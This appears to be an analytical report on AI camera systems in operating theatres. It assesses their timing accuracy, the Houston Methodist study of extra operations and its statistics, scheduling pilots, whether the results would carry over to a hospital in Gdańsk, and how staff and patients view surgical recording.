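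In *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) used observers instead of cameras to check the times nurses entered in the electronic record. The observers timed 1,217 events in the eight theatres of a children's hospital in Wisconsin. The recorded time was more than a minute off for 17 per cent of events, including 10 per cent of incisions, 14 per cent of patient entries and 20 per cent of patient exits. If the errors at entry and exit are independent, about 31 per cent of turnovers have a start or end time more than a minute off. The true figure could be higher in ordinary conditions, because the nurses knew about the observers.

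Most of these errors occurred because nurses entered times late. When nurses recorded an event as it happened, only 1.3 per cent of the times were more than a minute off, compared with 38 per cent when they recorded it over 20 minutes later. A hospital could therefore get much better data without cameras if nurses could record the few important events immediately. But the Wisconsin nurses had an average of 253 items to click through per case. Removing some of the less important items might help, although Bradley and colleagues doubt that it would reduce errors much unless the delays also stopped.

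### Measuring the steps of a turnover

Cameras can also record steps that hospitals don't normally time. In *Artificial intelligence-powered analysis of operating room turnover*, Smit, Mahtabfar and colleagues (2026) used AI cameras to divide 53 turnovers at an American teaching hospital into clearing, cleaning, waiting and setting up instruments. To protect patients' anonymity, recording started when one patient left and stopped when the next came in. Of these stages, instrument set-up varied most in length between specialties.

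| Type of surgery | Turnovers | Average turnover | Average instrument set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain and skull | 6 | 57 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Spine | 32 | 52 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Ear, nose and throat | 15 | 40 minutes | 17 minutes |

Each extra tray of instruments was associated with another 2.7 minutes of set-up. Removing two unnecessary trays might save about five minutes, but probably less, because complicated operations need more trays and also more preparation of other kinds. The number of trays explained only a third of the variation in set-up time. The average for brain and skull operations is also rough, because it is based on six cases. The link between trays and set-up time is still more useful than a finding that turnovers are too long, because the hospital can act on it by changing what it packs, and no delay alert would have revealed it.

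The largest time savings may lie outside turnover. Apella reports that turnover took up 24 per cent of theatre time in the knee replacement study, and that anaesthesia, preparation, surgery and finishing up took up the rest. Loo and colleagues compared staff after adjusting for the type of case, the day's workload and the rest of the team. Operating times varied by about 30 minutes across the middle half of surgeons, and setup times varied by about 10 minutes across the middle half of circulating nurses. UCK could make similar comparisons by matching Vetro's log with the staff rota.

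### What researchers learn from staged operations

Few hospitals let outsiders film surgery, so academic researchers often stage it. For *4D-OR*, Özsoy, Örnek and colleagues (2022) filmed ten simulated knee replacements with six ceiling-mounted depth cameras, taking one picture per second. Their software had to turn each moment into a scene graph, a set of statements about who is doing what, such as "head surgeon, drilling, patient". It reached a macro F1 of 0.75, which is the average of separate F1 scores for each type of relationship, so rare actions such as drilling counted as much as common ones.

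Mistakes were most likely when something blocked the view. The software sometimes confused drilling with sawing when it couldn't see the tool. In a second task, recognising each person's role, it scored 0.97 for the head surgeon but 0.51 for the anaesthetist, who often stood partly out of sight. Vetro could have similar trouble, since it is meant to log stages from the start of anaesthesia. The people in the recordings were also amateurs, filmed on a single day, with little variation between operations.

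The same group made a more realistic successor, *MM-OR* (Özsoy, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), in which real surgeons and other clinical staff performed robot-assisted knee replacements on a plastic knee wrapped in foam. The group filmed 17 operations of about 90 minutes over several days, as well as short clips of tasks done correctly and incorrectly. They used five depth cameras on the ceiling, close-up cameras, microphones worn by the staff, infrared tracking and data from the robot.

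Their best model used almost all of these sources, plus a record of earlier events in the operation, and had an F1 of 0.53 for scene graphs. An older model that used only the ceiling cameras scored 0.47, so the extra equipment brought a modest gain. In other tests, software scored 0.57 for recognising the stage of the robot's set-up, 0.55 for detecting when someone touched a sterile object with a non-sterile one, and 0.35 for predicting the next action. The scores of 0.75 and 0.53 are not strictly comparable because the recordings and relationships differ, but a newer model did worse on more realistic operations, which suggests that simple staging had made the task too easy.

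These scores are far below Apella's 0.97, but the tasks are very different. A patient leaving on a bed is a large, slow event visible to every camera, while a scalpel passing between two hands is small and over in a second. MM-OR also had only nine operations for training, compared with Apella's 137,517. Stage logging in Gdańsk is closer to Apella's task. Instrument tracking and operative notes require more of the detail that MM-OR's models often got wrong, so a good stage log would be little evidence that Vetro is ready for them.

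Özsoy and colleagues also tested a model that outlined people and objects. It scored 66.4 out of 100 when it could use the whole recording and 64.2 when it could use only the footage up to that point. If the same holds for recognising stages, a log that the software corrects after an operation would be slightly more reliable than the alerts it sends during the operation.

In *Surgical Re-enactment for Operating Room Workflow Datasets*, Friedrich, Ross and colleagues (2026) have since published a more careful procedure for staging operations. The Munich team measured a real theatre, rebuilt it, shadowed the staff they were going to play, and filmed ten complete staged eye operations with five depth cameras. A director noted every mistake, which made the recordings easier to label. Some takes included a planned mishap, such as a dropped instrument.

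The performers were still researchers, but Friedrich and colleagues argue that the order and location of events matter more for recognising stages than the precision of each gesture. This is plausible for a patient's arrival or the draping, but less so for delays, which in real theatres come from missing porters, late surgeons and unplanned interruptions. A clinical expert found the final takes close to reality, but the team has not yet compared the timing of the takes with logs from real operations.

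Real operations can be filmed with less intrusive equipment. *Automated surgical workflow recognition in privacy-preserving depth videos of the operating room* covers 21 real keyhole operations filmed with depth cameras, which show shapes but not recognisable people. The best models' estimates of the length of four broad phases were off by 35 to 44 seconds on average. The shortest phase lasted about six minutes, so this is accurate enough for planning. VitVio captures more revealing pictures and promises to blur faces, but the depth study suggests that a stage log may not need such pictures.

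### Blocked views, rare operations and new hospitals

Published accuracy figures can leave out the hardest cases. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* describes software that detects when staff cover the patient with drapes, a sign that surgery is about to begin. It succeeded in 95 of 96 videos, but the researchers had excluded five videos with transparent drapes and six in which a robot's arms, a lamp or something else hid the bed. A hospital can't exclude such operations from its schedule, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 99 to 89 per cent. The median timing error was 19 seconds, but the standard deviation was 166 seconds, which means that a few errors were several minutes long.

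Rare operations are also difficult to recognise, because a model learns mostly from frequent examples. Özsoy and colleagues found that their model performed poorly on infrequent relationships. At UCK, software could be trained on many more cataract operations than lung transplants. Stanford's nurses recorded times least accurately for transplants, so the operations that most need automatic timestamps may also be those with the fewest training examples.

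A new hospital also has unfamiliar rooms. *Contextual Operating Room Monitoring*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, argues that software trained on theatre videos transfers poorly because every theatre looks different and every camera has its own viewpoint. Logs from medical devices transfer better, but they only record when staff use the device. PanORama can handle new camera positions, which solves part of the problem. Gürbüz and colleagues tested it on 4D-OR and MM-OR, so their results don't show that it can cope with different drapes, equipment and routines.

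Apella trained its system in 315 theatres, which should make it more adaptable than one trained in a few rooms. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested its full set of events in the Houston heart and chest theatres. Lengyel and colleagues had checked only its detection of patients entering and leaving. VitVio has not published how many theatres or operations it used for training, so there is even less reason to assume that Vetro's accuracy elsewhere will carry over to Gdańsk.

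UCK could measure how many events Vetro misses by having staff watch a random sample of complete recordings and note the time of each event without seeing Vetro's log. A hundred cases with 14 events each would give 1,400 timestamps, enough to measure overall recall to within about one percentage point if it is near 98 per cent. The estimate for a single type of event would be much less precise, since two missed incisions out of 100 would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent. Rare operations would need separate checks over a longer period, because even ten lung transplants without a missed incision could not rule out a miss rate of 25 per cent.

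## Houston Methodist's test of whether cameras lead to more operations

Accurate timestamps help patients only if the hospital uses them. The Stanford evaluation that Pennic reported only compared timestamps, but Nguyen and colleagues counted operations at Houston Methodist. They compared the hospital's 15 heart and chest theatres that had Apella's cameras with 11 sites in the same hospital group that had none. They estimated that the cameras led to about 25 more operations a month in those theatres, a rise of 7 per cent. One statistical test suggests that the rise was not due to chance, but another was inconclusive.

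### Building a comparison

The 15 theatres are in Walter Tower, part of the group's main teaching hospital, and handle about 4,000 operations a year. The study covers June to November 2022, before the system went live, and December 2022 to September 2023, after it did. In those 16 months Walter Tower did 5,417 operations and the other sites 116,098. The count leaves out emergencies, which can't be scheduled, and maternity units and day-surgery centres, whose work is too different.

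Nguyen and colleagues compared Walter Tower with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of sites without cameras that closely follows Walter Tower's figures from before the cameras were installed. They could not run a randomised trial because the hospital had already chosen where to put the cameras. Comparing Walter Tower only with its own past would be misleading, because the number of operations can rise for many other reasons, such as new surgeons or recovery from the pandemic.

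In an invented example, hospital A installs cameras and hospitals B and C do not. Before the installation, the average of B's and C's monthly numbers of operations is close to A's.

| | Monthly operations before | Monthly operations after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with cameras | 100 | 115 | +15 |
| B | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| C | 128 | 134 | +6 |
| Half B plus half C | 99 | 107 | +8 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the cameras with 15 extra operations a month. But the mix rose by eight without any cameras, so A would probably have grown too. Subtracting one change from the other is called difference-in-differences:

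effect = (115 − 100) − (107 − 99) = 7

In a real study, software chooses the weights. It looks for non-negative weights that add up to one and make the squared monthly gaps before the installation as small as possible. For Walter Tower, five sites received a weight. The main theatres of the same hospital made up 36 per cent of the mix, another of its theatre suites 32 per cent and the San Jacinto hospital 18 per cent. Before the cameras went live, the mix typically differed from Walter Tower's monthly total by only about three operations.

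The close match offers only limited reassurance, because the software could combine the 11 sites in many ways and had only six months to match. Walter Tower's work also differs from that of the other sites. Its operations last 250 minutes on average, compared with 123 elsewhere, and each open theatre handles 1.3 a day, compared with 2.2. A mix of other sites can reproduce its monthly total, but demand for general surgery may not rise and fall with demand for heart surgery.

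### Why two tests disagree

The difference-in-differences estimate is 24.7 extra operations a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 41.0. An average month had 339 operations, so the estimated gain is about 7 per cent, and the true gain could plausibly be from 2.5 to 12 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues call the 339 a baseline, although it is the average for all 16 months, including those with the cameras. This makes little difference, since their separate estimate of the proportional change is also about 7 per cent.

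The p-value is 0.006, which means that a gap at least this large would arise 0.6 per cent of the time if the cameras had no effect and the regression's assumptions held. Because the study tested six outcomes, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each p-value by six, which is known as the Bonferroni correction. The corrected p-value is 0.036, still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but for the proportional change it is 0.081, which is above the threshold.

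The researchers also ran a permutation test. They treated each comparison site in turn as if it had received the cameras, built a synthetic control for it and compared the prediction errors before and after December 2022. If the cameras had a real effect, Walter Tower's errors should grow more than those of the other sites. They grew about ninefold, calculated from the published figures, but one site without cameras had a larger increase. Walter Tower ranked second of 11, which gives a p-value of 2/11, or 0.182. The ranking omits one comparison site because the software could not find a stable mix of other sites to match it.

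The tests give different results because they measure chance differently. The regression compares the average gap with the scatter from month to month and treats each month as separate evidence. But if a busy surgeon joined Walter Tower in January, that one change would raise all the later months, and the regression would still treat them as separate evidence. The permutation test allows for such lasting shifts by measuring how often they happen at sites without cameras. Its weakness is the small number of sites. Even if Walter Tower had ranked first of the 11, the p-value would have been 1/11, or 0.091, and reaching 0.05 would have required at least 20 sites.

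The published standard error also implies that the gap between Walter Tower and its synthetic control began to vary widely after the launch, with a standard deviation of about 18 operations around its average of 25. The mix therefore could not predict later months as well as its typical error of three operations before the launch suggests. A real gain is still the more likely explanation, but 7 per cent is a rough estimate of its size.

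### Where the extra operations came from

None of the other outcomes changed significantly.

| Outcome at Walter Tower | Estimated change | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open theatres per day | +0.27 | −0.24 to +0.77 |
| Operations per open theatre per day | +0.035 | −0.050 to +0.119 |
| Unplanned minutes after 3 p.m., per theatre per day | −0.8 | −2.9 to +1.4 |
| Median late start, minutes per operation | −2.7 | −5.9 to +0.5 |
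| Total minutes with a patient in theatre, per month | −1,715 | −8,122 to +4,692 |

The first two rows suggest that Walter Tower opened about 3 per cent more theatres a day and did about 3 per cent more operations in each. If so, roughly half of the gain came from opening theatres more often, which requires staff to run them. Both figures are too imprecise to confirm this. Staff did report that the system gave them the confidence to fit in more cases by showing them which rooms were underused.

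The total time that patients spent in the theatres did not rise, because the average operation shortened from 259 to 246 minutes. Nguyen and colleagues found that the same specialties made up 86 per cent of operations at Walter Tower before and 87 per cent after, and that the most frequent procedures were the same. This suggests that Walter Tower did not simply take on easier cases, though they acknowledge that the cases within each specialty could still have become somewhat shorter.

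Shorter turnovers can explain very little of the gain, because they rarely make room for another long operation. If a theatre is open for 480 minutes, each operation lasts L minutes and each turnover T minutes, the number of operations that fit is the following, rounded down:

(480 + T) / (L + T)

The extra T in the numerator is there because no turnover follows the last operation within the working day.

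| Length of operation | With 30-minute turnovers | With 24-minute turnovers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 operations (8.5 before rounding) | 9 operations (9.3) |
| 90 minutes | 4 operations (4.3) | 4 operations (4.4) |

The faster turnovers save 18 minutes in the theatre with 90-minute operations. To fit in a fifth operation, the team would have to cut each turnover to seven and a half minutes.

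Walter Tower handled 339 operations a month, at 1.31 per open theatre per day. That works out to about 259 theatre-days and only about 80 turnovers a month. Saving six minutes on each turnover would free 480 minutes, enough for two operations of average length. Taking 13 minutes off every operation would free about 4,400 minutes, enough for 18. The gain therefore probably came mostly from reducing the time patients spent in the theatre, where waiting for a surgeon or a slow start to anaesthesia can add minutes. This doesn't help VitVio's case in Gdańsk, because one of Vetro's three initial functions there is to get teams ready for the next patient, which mainly affects turnovers.

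### Cameras, management and ownership

Houston Methodist changed how it managed its theatres as well as installing cameras. Managers reviewed the timing and video of turnovers, and the people in charge of cleaning and infection control looked for faster routines. Anaesthesia leaders worked with colleagues whose patients spent unusually long in theatre before or after surgery. Surgeons started receiving text messages when their patients were ready. Nguyen and colleagues say their estimate covers the combined effect of the technology and the management changes, and cannot separate the two.

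Hospitals can make such changes without cameras. One project, published by the American College of Surgeons, raised the share of first operations starting on time by requiring teams to meet at 7:15, fifteen minutes before the patient was due in theatre. Nguyen and colleagues cite an American children's hospital that shortened its turnovers by having staff do more tasks in parallel. They argue that cameras avoid the many hours of manual data collection that such projects take. Cameras would then support good management with less work, but hospitals would still need good management.

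Another weakness is that doctors joined and left Walter Tower during the 16 months, and the hospital reassigned rooms and time slots. If a surgeon who did ten operations a month moved there from the hospital's main theatres, Walter Tower would gain ten operations a month and the synthetic control would lose 3.6, because the main theatres make up 36 per cent of it. The estimated effect would rise by 13.6 operations a month, even though the hospital group as a whole did no more operations. Nguyen and colleagues do not report such a move, but they list the changes in staff and rooms as a limitation.

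Nguyen and colleagues reply that they know of no major efficiency projects at the comparison sites, and that any such project would have made Walter Tower's gain look smaller. They are right about efficiency projects, but they do not address surgeons or patients moving between sites. They also argue that the cameras probably contributed independently, because staffing costs did not rise correspondingly. That argument is weak, since asking anaesthetists to start faster does not raise staffing costs either.

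Another problem is that workers were installing cameras during three of the six months that serve as the "before" period. Staff may have started changing their habits early, which would make the later gain look too small, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. But when they repeated the analysis with only June to August as the "before" period, the estimate fell instead of rising and was no longer statistically significant, though the proportional estimate remained significant. Neither result is strong evidence, because a mix of up to 11 sites can match three months almost perfectly by chance.

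The people behind the study also had an interest in a favourable result. Apella's Nate Hilger ran the original analysis, using monthly totals without access to patient records. An analyst at Houston Methodist then repeated it with the same totals. This guards against calculation errors, but not against favourable choices about what to measure or which sites to include. Healthcare Innovation's *Houston Methodist Among Investors in Apella’s $80M Series B* reports that the hospital group owns part of the company, so the analyst's employer had a financial interest too. The group had joined that funding round months before the paper appeared. In the announcement by Apella (2026), Roberta Schwartz, an executive of the group who co-wrote the paper, praised the technology's impact.

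Apella's marketing goes further than the paper. Apella attributes the extra operations to "the same staff", although doctors joined and left, and dates the data to 2024 and 2025 instead of 2022 and 2023. It also quotes Schwartz as saying the method was designed to demonstrate causation, but the paper describes the gain as "associated with, rather than caused by" the system. Apella adds that a separate analysis of several hospital groups found two more operations per theatre per month. Houston's gain is similar, at about 1.6 per theatre, but Apella does not explain in the announcement what the other hospitals' figures were compared with.

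### The earlier pilot figures

Houston Methodist had previously reported better results from a pilot in 36 orthopaedic and heart and chest theatres. It said the pilot brought 15 per cent more operations, 20 per cent shorter turnovers and a 43 per cent improvement in first operations starting on time. The group extended the system to all its hospitals in early 2024.

The hospital describes no comparison group for these figures, so any growth that would have happened anyway is credited to the cameras. In the invented example, the same approach would have more than doubled the apparent effect, from seven operations to 15. The orthopaedic theatres may also have gained more than the heart theatres because their operations are usually shorter. The figure of 43 per cent is ambiguous too. If half of the first operations had started on time before, a relative increase of 43 per cent would bring the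 share to 72 per cent, while an increase of 43 percentage points would bring it to 93 per cent. The later study did not formally test turnovers or on-time first starts, so the pilot's claims about both still lack a controlled comparison.

*Houston Methodist added OR cameras*, in Becker's Hospital Review, credits the cameras with 1,510 more cases in its headline. Walter Tower's estimated gain adds up to about 250 over ten months. The headline figure must therefore cover more theatres or a longer period, or include growth unrelated to the cameras.

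Apella's *How Houston Methodist Reduced Long Turnover Times by 16%* reports that robotic chest surgery teams cut their turnovers by 9.2 minutes, which implies a starting point of about 58 minutes. Apella selected teams with long turnovers for this comparison. Such teams tend to improve even without intervention, because some were slow only through bad luck or a run of difficult cases. Apella also estimated the extra capacity rather than counting operations.

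Results from other hospitals have the same weakness as Houston's. *3 Ways AI Is Rewriting the Rules of OR Efficiency*, from AORN, the American association of theatre nurses, describes a hospital where the share of first operations of the day that started on time rose from 62 to 78 per cent within a few months of introducing AI. The hospital had also launched a department-wide campaign to hold staff accountable for delays, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the software.

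### Correcting the schedule

Apella's *How Houston Methodist Improved Scheduling Accuracy to Cut Late OR Days* describes a second Houston project, an eight-week scheduling pilot from May to July 2025. Software flagged planned operations whose booked time was probably far too short or too long, and schedulers corrected the bookings. The software that suggests durations was not in use at Walter Tower during the earlier study, so the 7 per cent gain is not evidence of its effect.

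| Booked time compared with actual time | Before | During the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes | 29% | 68% |
| More than 30 minutes too short | 60% | 16% |
| More than 30 minutes too long (the remainder) | 11% | 16% |

The improvement is large, but the two columns may cover different kinds of days. Apella reports the later results for days with flagged operations, while the earlier ones come from a general comparison of booked and actual times at six sites. The account mentions no comparison group.

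On days with corrected bookings, each theatre had 69 fewer minutes of unplanned late work. Staff did not necessarily go home earlier. If a list is due to end at 15:00 but ends at 16:09, a realistic booking turns 69 minutes of unplanned late work into planned work. Staff still benefit from knowing in advance, and the hospital can move the last patient to another theatre. Apella claims that the number of operations did not fall, but does not claim that it rose.

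Independent research also suggests that better forecasts improve punctuality more than they increase the number of operations. *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management*, a review, summarises a randomised trial with 683 patients at an American hospital. Software predicted the length of bowel and gynaecological operations more accurately than the usual method, and patients waited less, but the time between operations stayed the same. Lex and colleagues (2025) found that schedules based on machine learning significantly reduced overtime but left 70 to 192 more minutes of theatre time unused. A hospital that wants shorter waiting lists might prefer some overtime to unused theatre time.

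Forecasting is harder when operations are rare, because software has few past cases to learn from. Periop Leader (2026) reports that in Florida's inpatient theatres, procedures that a hospital performed only once or twice a quarter made up about 55 per cent of all cases in 2024. More data may not help much. *Percentages of Surgical Procedure Combinations That Were Performed Just Once or Twice*, the study behind those figures, cites earlier research in which increasing the number of past cases from one to 39 reduced the average delay at the start of an operation by only four minutes. UCK's surgery is varied enough to have the same problem, so Vetro's log may take a long time to improve planning for the hospital's less common operations.

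The effect of more accurate bookings also depends on whether the original ones were too short or too long. Lengthening short bookings fills the schedule, so the hospital may have to plan fewer operations, while shortening long ones makes room for more. Most Houston bookings were too short, whereas Proximie's week of British data showed more time lost to early finishes than to overruns. UCK has not published whether its planners tend to book too little time or too much.

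### Whether the result would carry over to Gdańsk

UCK could gain 7 per cent only if its operations involve avoidable waiting, because most of Walter Tower's extra time probably came from reducing it. UCK also does heart surgery and transplants, so some of its theatres may resemble Walter Tower's. Turnovers matter more in theatres with short operations, so the Houston result is a poor guide to what Vetro might achieve there.

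UCK's managers would also have to act on the data. In Houston, the system only supplied information, and anaesthetists, cleaners and surgeons all changed how they worked. VitVio and UCK have announced what the software will do, but not who will review its findings or what powers the reviewers will have to change routines. If nobody has time to review the findings, the Houston study gives little reason to expect more operations.

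Every extra patient needs a bed after surgery. *Predictive analytics for cardio-thoracic surgery duration* (Nikolova-Simons, Keldermann and colleagues, 2023) treats the type of bed and the length of the hospital stay as essential to scheduling heart and chest surgery, along with the length of the operation. If 25 extra patients a month each spent two days in intensive care, they would fill between one and two more beds on average. If no beds were free, UCK would have to postpone operations even if its theatres had time for them.

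Staff could limit UCK just as much. *Development of Predictive Model of Surgical Case Durations Using Machine Learning Approach* lists both available personnel and hospital beds as things a theatre schedule has to take into account. Shorter operations would let the same team treat more people in a day. But if about half of Houston's gain came from opening theatres more often, UCK could match that half only if it had enough nurses and anaesthetists to run them. Poland is short of both, so UCK can more realistically hope to match the half that came from doing more in each open theatre.

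Apella presents extra operations to American hospital executives as a source of revenue. But where UCK's contracts with the National Health Fund cap the amount of treatment, a faster theatre could just reach the cap sooner. A hospital working 7 per cent above the planned pace would use up its yearly allowance more than three weeks early. It would then have to slow down, persuade the fund to pay for more or bear the cost itself. Extra operations that aren't capped would bring in more income, as in Houston. Whether Vetro shortens the queues may therefore depend partly on which operations the fund pays for without limit, and UCK could take that into account when choosing its first theatres.

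## How recording affects staff and patients

Houston Methodist needed anaesthetists, cleaners and surgeons to change how they worked, and staff who distrust the cameras have little reason to do that. Neither VitVio nor its hospitals seem to have published anything about how theatre staff or patients feel about Vetro. There is much more evidence on the Operating Room Black Box, an older system that records surgery so teams can learn from their mistakes.

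### The Operating Room Black Box

The surgeon Teodor Grantcharov based the Operating Room Black Box on aircraft flight recorders. *Black Box Technology Shines Light on Improving OR Safety, Efficiency* (Peregrin, 2023) quotes him calling the operating room "one of the most secretive environments in modern society". According to *Bringing the patient voice into the operating room*, the system records sound and video from the room, the view from the camera inside the patient during keyhole surgery, and physiological data. U of T Magazine's *What Really Makes Surgery Safer* reports that clinicians in Toronto also wear heart-rate monitors. *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* describes how trained raters and software together analyse the recordings at the Ottawa Hospital, which adopted the system in 2018.

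Vetro's first functions in Gdańsk deal with the timing of events. The Black Box also captures how well people operate and what they say to each other, so staff may object to it more strongly than to Vetro.

Jung and colleagues published the first-year results in Annals of Surgery in 2020. Raters reviewed recordings of 132 keyhole operations at a Canadian hospital and counted errors, distractions and events that could harm the patient. They found a median of 20 errors per operation, according to *The OR black box in urology* (Risch, Hügelmann and colleagues, 2026). These errors did not necessarily injure anyone. In a similar study of stomach bypass operations, common problems included a poor view of the tissue and inadequate grasping force. The distractions included alarms, opening doors, irrelevant conversation and late colleagues, according to *Smart Operating Room in Digestive Surgery*.

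Fully qualified surgeons scored higher for technical skill than trainees, which suggests that the ratings reflect real differences in skill and also shows that the recordings can be used to grade staff.

Some later papers overstate these results. *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* (Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues, 2026) cites the first-year study as showing that errors fell significantly after a year of recording. But *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* (Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as a count of what went wrong and mentions no fall in errors.

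Siegel and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of the Black Box published from 2018 to 2024. The pooled rate of distractions was about one per minute. The three studies that counted errors averaged 0.15 per minute, or one every six or seven minutes, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.31. An error rate can't be negative, and three small, conflicting studies can establish little about the true rate. Most of the 17 studies were early, descriptive work, and Grantcharov co-wrote 13 of the 17.

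The largest studies looked at the surgical safety checklist, a series of checks that the team makes aloud before, during and after an operation. In 4,581 operations at an American hospital, patients did better when the team followed the checklist more closely. Teams that take the checklist seriously may be more careful in other ways, so the checklist may not explain all of the difference. Grantcharov told Stanford Medicine (2022) that clinicians often overestimate how well they comply.

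A recording can show whether staff paid attention during a safety check, which a completed checklist can't. For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, researchers watched 45 gynaecological operations and counted how many people were paying attention during each check. At the final check, a median of five people were in the room and three were focused on it. This information is useful, but few nurses would regard measuring their attention as anonymous timekeeping.

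The review describes no study comparing patients' outcomes in theatres with and without the Black Box. There is good evidence that the Black Box finds problems, but not yet that it makes surgery safer.

Surgical Safety Technologies' undated product page, *Achieve surgical excellence with the OR Black Box*, now promotes the system for efficiency as well as safety and promises "de-identified data". Stanford Medicine had already suggested using the system to flag long turnovers and find their causes, a role similar to Vetro's.

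### What worries staff

Slosse and colleagues surveyed 699 French theatre professionals in 2023 and 2024 about recorders like the Black Box. Their fears were similar across professions.

| Expected problem | Surgeons | Scrub nurses | Anaesthetists | Nurse anaesthetists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and control by superiors | 84% | 78% | 86% | 76% |
| More stress for professionals and patients | 75% | 81% | 83% | 78% |
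| Less autonomy | 71% | 72% | 77% | 64% |
| Worse relations between colleagues | 73% | 66% | 69% | 65% |

About 77 per cent also feared that someone would use the recordings against them in a legal dispute. More than half said they would feel mistrustful in a theatre with a recorder, and fewer than a quarter would be enthusiastic. Most expected recording to benefit training, but only 52 per cent of the surgical staff and 38 per cent of the anaesthesia staff expected it to help with the time between operations, which UCK hopes to improve.

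Only 11 per cent of respondents had personal experience of such a recorder, so these are mostly opinions about something they hadn't tried. Most people who opened the questionnaire did not complete it, and those with strong views may have been more likely to finish. Still, a hospital that installs cameras has to deal with the fears its staff have beforehand.

*Integrating Image-Based Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, by Nguyen, Holderread and colleagues (June 2025), reported more specific worries among staff at Houston Methodist. Staff feared leaks of patient videos, malpractice claims and investigations by the human resources department. Some also worried that surgeons would be less frank with trainees if a microphone was on. That would be a loss in a teaching hospital such as UCK, and stage logs wouldn't record it.

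The hospital responded by limiting storage to 30 days for video and seven for sound. Only the chief quality officer, the head of the department and the head of the theatre committee may view recordings made between incision and closure, and the surgeon is told when they do. In the first full year, they viewed such recordings fewer than ten times. Hospital executives also promised not to use the recordings to punish staff.

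Houston's policy protects surgeons better than nurses and cleaners. Management decides who may watch the set-up and clean-up, when nurses and cleaners do much of their work and surgeons are often elsewhere. Turnovers fall entirely within these less protected periods, so a hospital that copied the policy for a system like Vetro would give staff weaker protection during the time that matters most for getting the next patient in.

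Cameras in the operating theatres of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston led to a labour dispute in 2024. Nurses told CBS News (*Nurses at Boston hospital say operating room cameras violate staff and patient*) that they learned of the cameras only after workers had installed them on the theatre walls. Jim McCarthy, a union representative, said that neither staff nor patients had agreed to filming. The hospital replied that the cameras belonged to a system it had used since 2008, showed only the surgical field and recorded nothing. It also said that the cameras worked only when nurses switched them on, but the nurses said they did not do this.

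Danford (2024), in *OR camera privacy concerns influence nursing strike negotiations*, reports that a dispute over operating-room cameras added tension to strike negotiations that were already difficult. The nurses and their employer disagreed about what the cameras did, which an explanation before installation might have prevented. The talks ended in a tentative agreement.

Nurses' organisations disagree about AI in hospitals. In 2024 National Nurses United, an American union, published a survey under a headline saying that AI "degrades and undermines patient safety". Wells and Park (2026) cite the survey in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. In *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*,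 Diaz (2026) reports a survey in which 65 per cent of hospital nursing professionals described behavioural tracking. Neither source is specifically about theatre cameras.

AORN (2026), the theatre nurses' association, is much more positive. Its press release praises the cameras at AdventHealth Celebration, a Florida hospital, and credits the manager, Nicholas DeStefano, with keeping the staff's trust. The American College of Surgeons has also covered the Black Box favourably in its Bulletin, where Peregrin's article appeared. The views differ partly because a union negotiates over working conditions, while AORN and the college mainly promote good practice.

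### What changed minds

The head of ear, nose and throat surgery at the Houston hospital was unsure at first how the hospital would use the recordings and inform people about them. Three years later, the surgeon was "a strong supporter" and found the system useful for running the department. This is one person's view, chosen by the hospital, and a department head gains more from such data than a nurse. In 2025 the hospital was still preparing a survey of doctors and nurses for its later installations.

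DeStefano held open forums before and during the change and promised that nobody would use video to punish mistakes. In Ottawa, the researchers interviewed staff about their concerns and recruited supporters among nurses, anaesthetists, surgeons and patients. Experience may also matter. In *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)* (2025), a survey of 50 nurses at an Ontario hospital, those with less than 20 years' experience gave higher average scores on nine questions about the recorder. The survey was small, so the difference may not hold elsewhere.

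A hospital that promises not to punish mistakes can still use recordings in other ways that affect staff. According to AORN, AdventHealth used patterns of staff entering and leaving the theatre to adjust staffing and "streamline" breaks. The press release mentions no disciplinary action, but the cameras still changed the nurses' working day. The surgical podcast Behind the Knife suggests that the Black Box may one day affect how hospitals evaluate surgeons and what they allow them to do. Surgeons who accepted the system as a teaching aid might feel differently about these uses.

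French staff seem open to rules of this kind but not convinced that they would be enough. About 95 per cent wanted formal consent from both patients and staff, and even more wanted clear limits on the use of the data. But only 53 per cent of surgical staff and 38 per cent of anaesthesia staff thought precautions could avoid the risks.

### What patients accept

Patients view recording much more favourably. In Slosse and colleagues' survey, 85 per cent of 132 patients supported it. Risch and colleagues found that 304 of 316 patients (96 per cent) awaiting urological surgery in Kiel, Germany, agreed to have video of their operation stored. They also cite a Danish study in which 98 per cent of 306 patients accepted the Black Box.

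Both surveys probably overstate support. The French researchers recruited patients through patient associations, and more than a third had suffered complications, which gave them unusual reasons to want a record. In Kiel, the surgeon handed out the questionnaire while discussing the operation. The answers were anonymous, but patients about to have surgery may not want to seem difficult. Even so, the bias would have to be large for support measured at 96 per cent to be below half in reality.

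The support came with conditions. In Kiel, 95 per cent wanted a spoken and written explanation, and 85 per cent wanted the hospital to anonymise data before passing it on. Willingness to share data also depends on who receives it. Risch and colleagues mention a British survey in which 78 per cent of patients would share health data with the NHS, but only 26 per cent with commercial companies. A hospital that buys a system like Vetro should therefore explain what the company can see, as well as what the hospital will do with the results.

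Houston Methodist relies on its general consent form, which mentions technologies that record patients' images, sounds, vital signs and movements. In the form, the hospital promises not to share recordings with third parties. But Nguyen, Holderread and colleagues refer to "business partners who hold the recordings", so the hospital presumably doesn't count contractors as third parties, which few patients would guess.

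In Boston, patients signed a form on the day of surgery that allowed photos and recordings for education and research but did not specifically mention videotaping. George Annas, a professor of health law at Boston University, told CBS News that the form was not enough. He thinks someone should talk to the patient about the recording and make sure they understand it.

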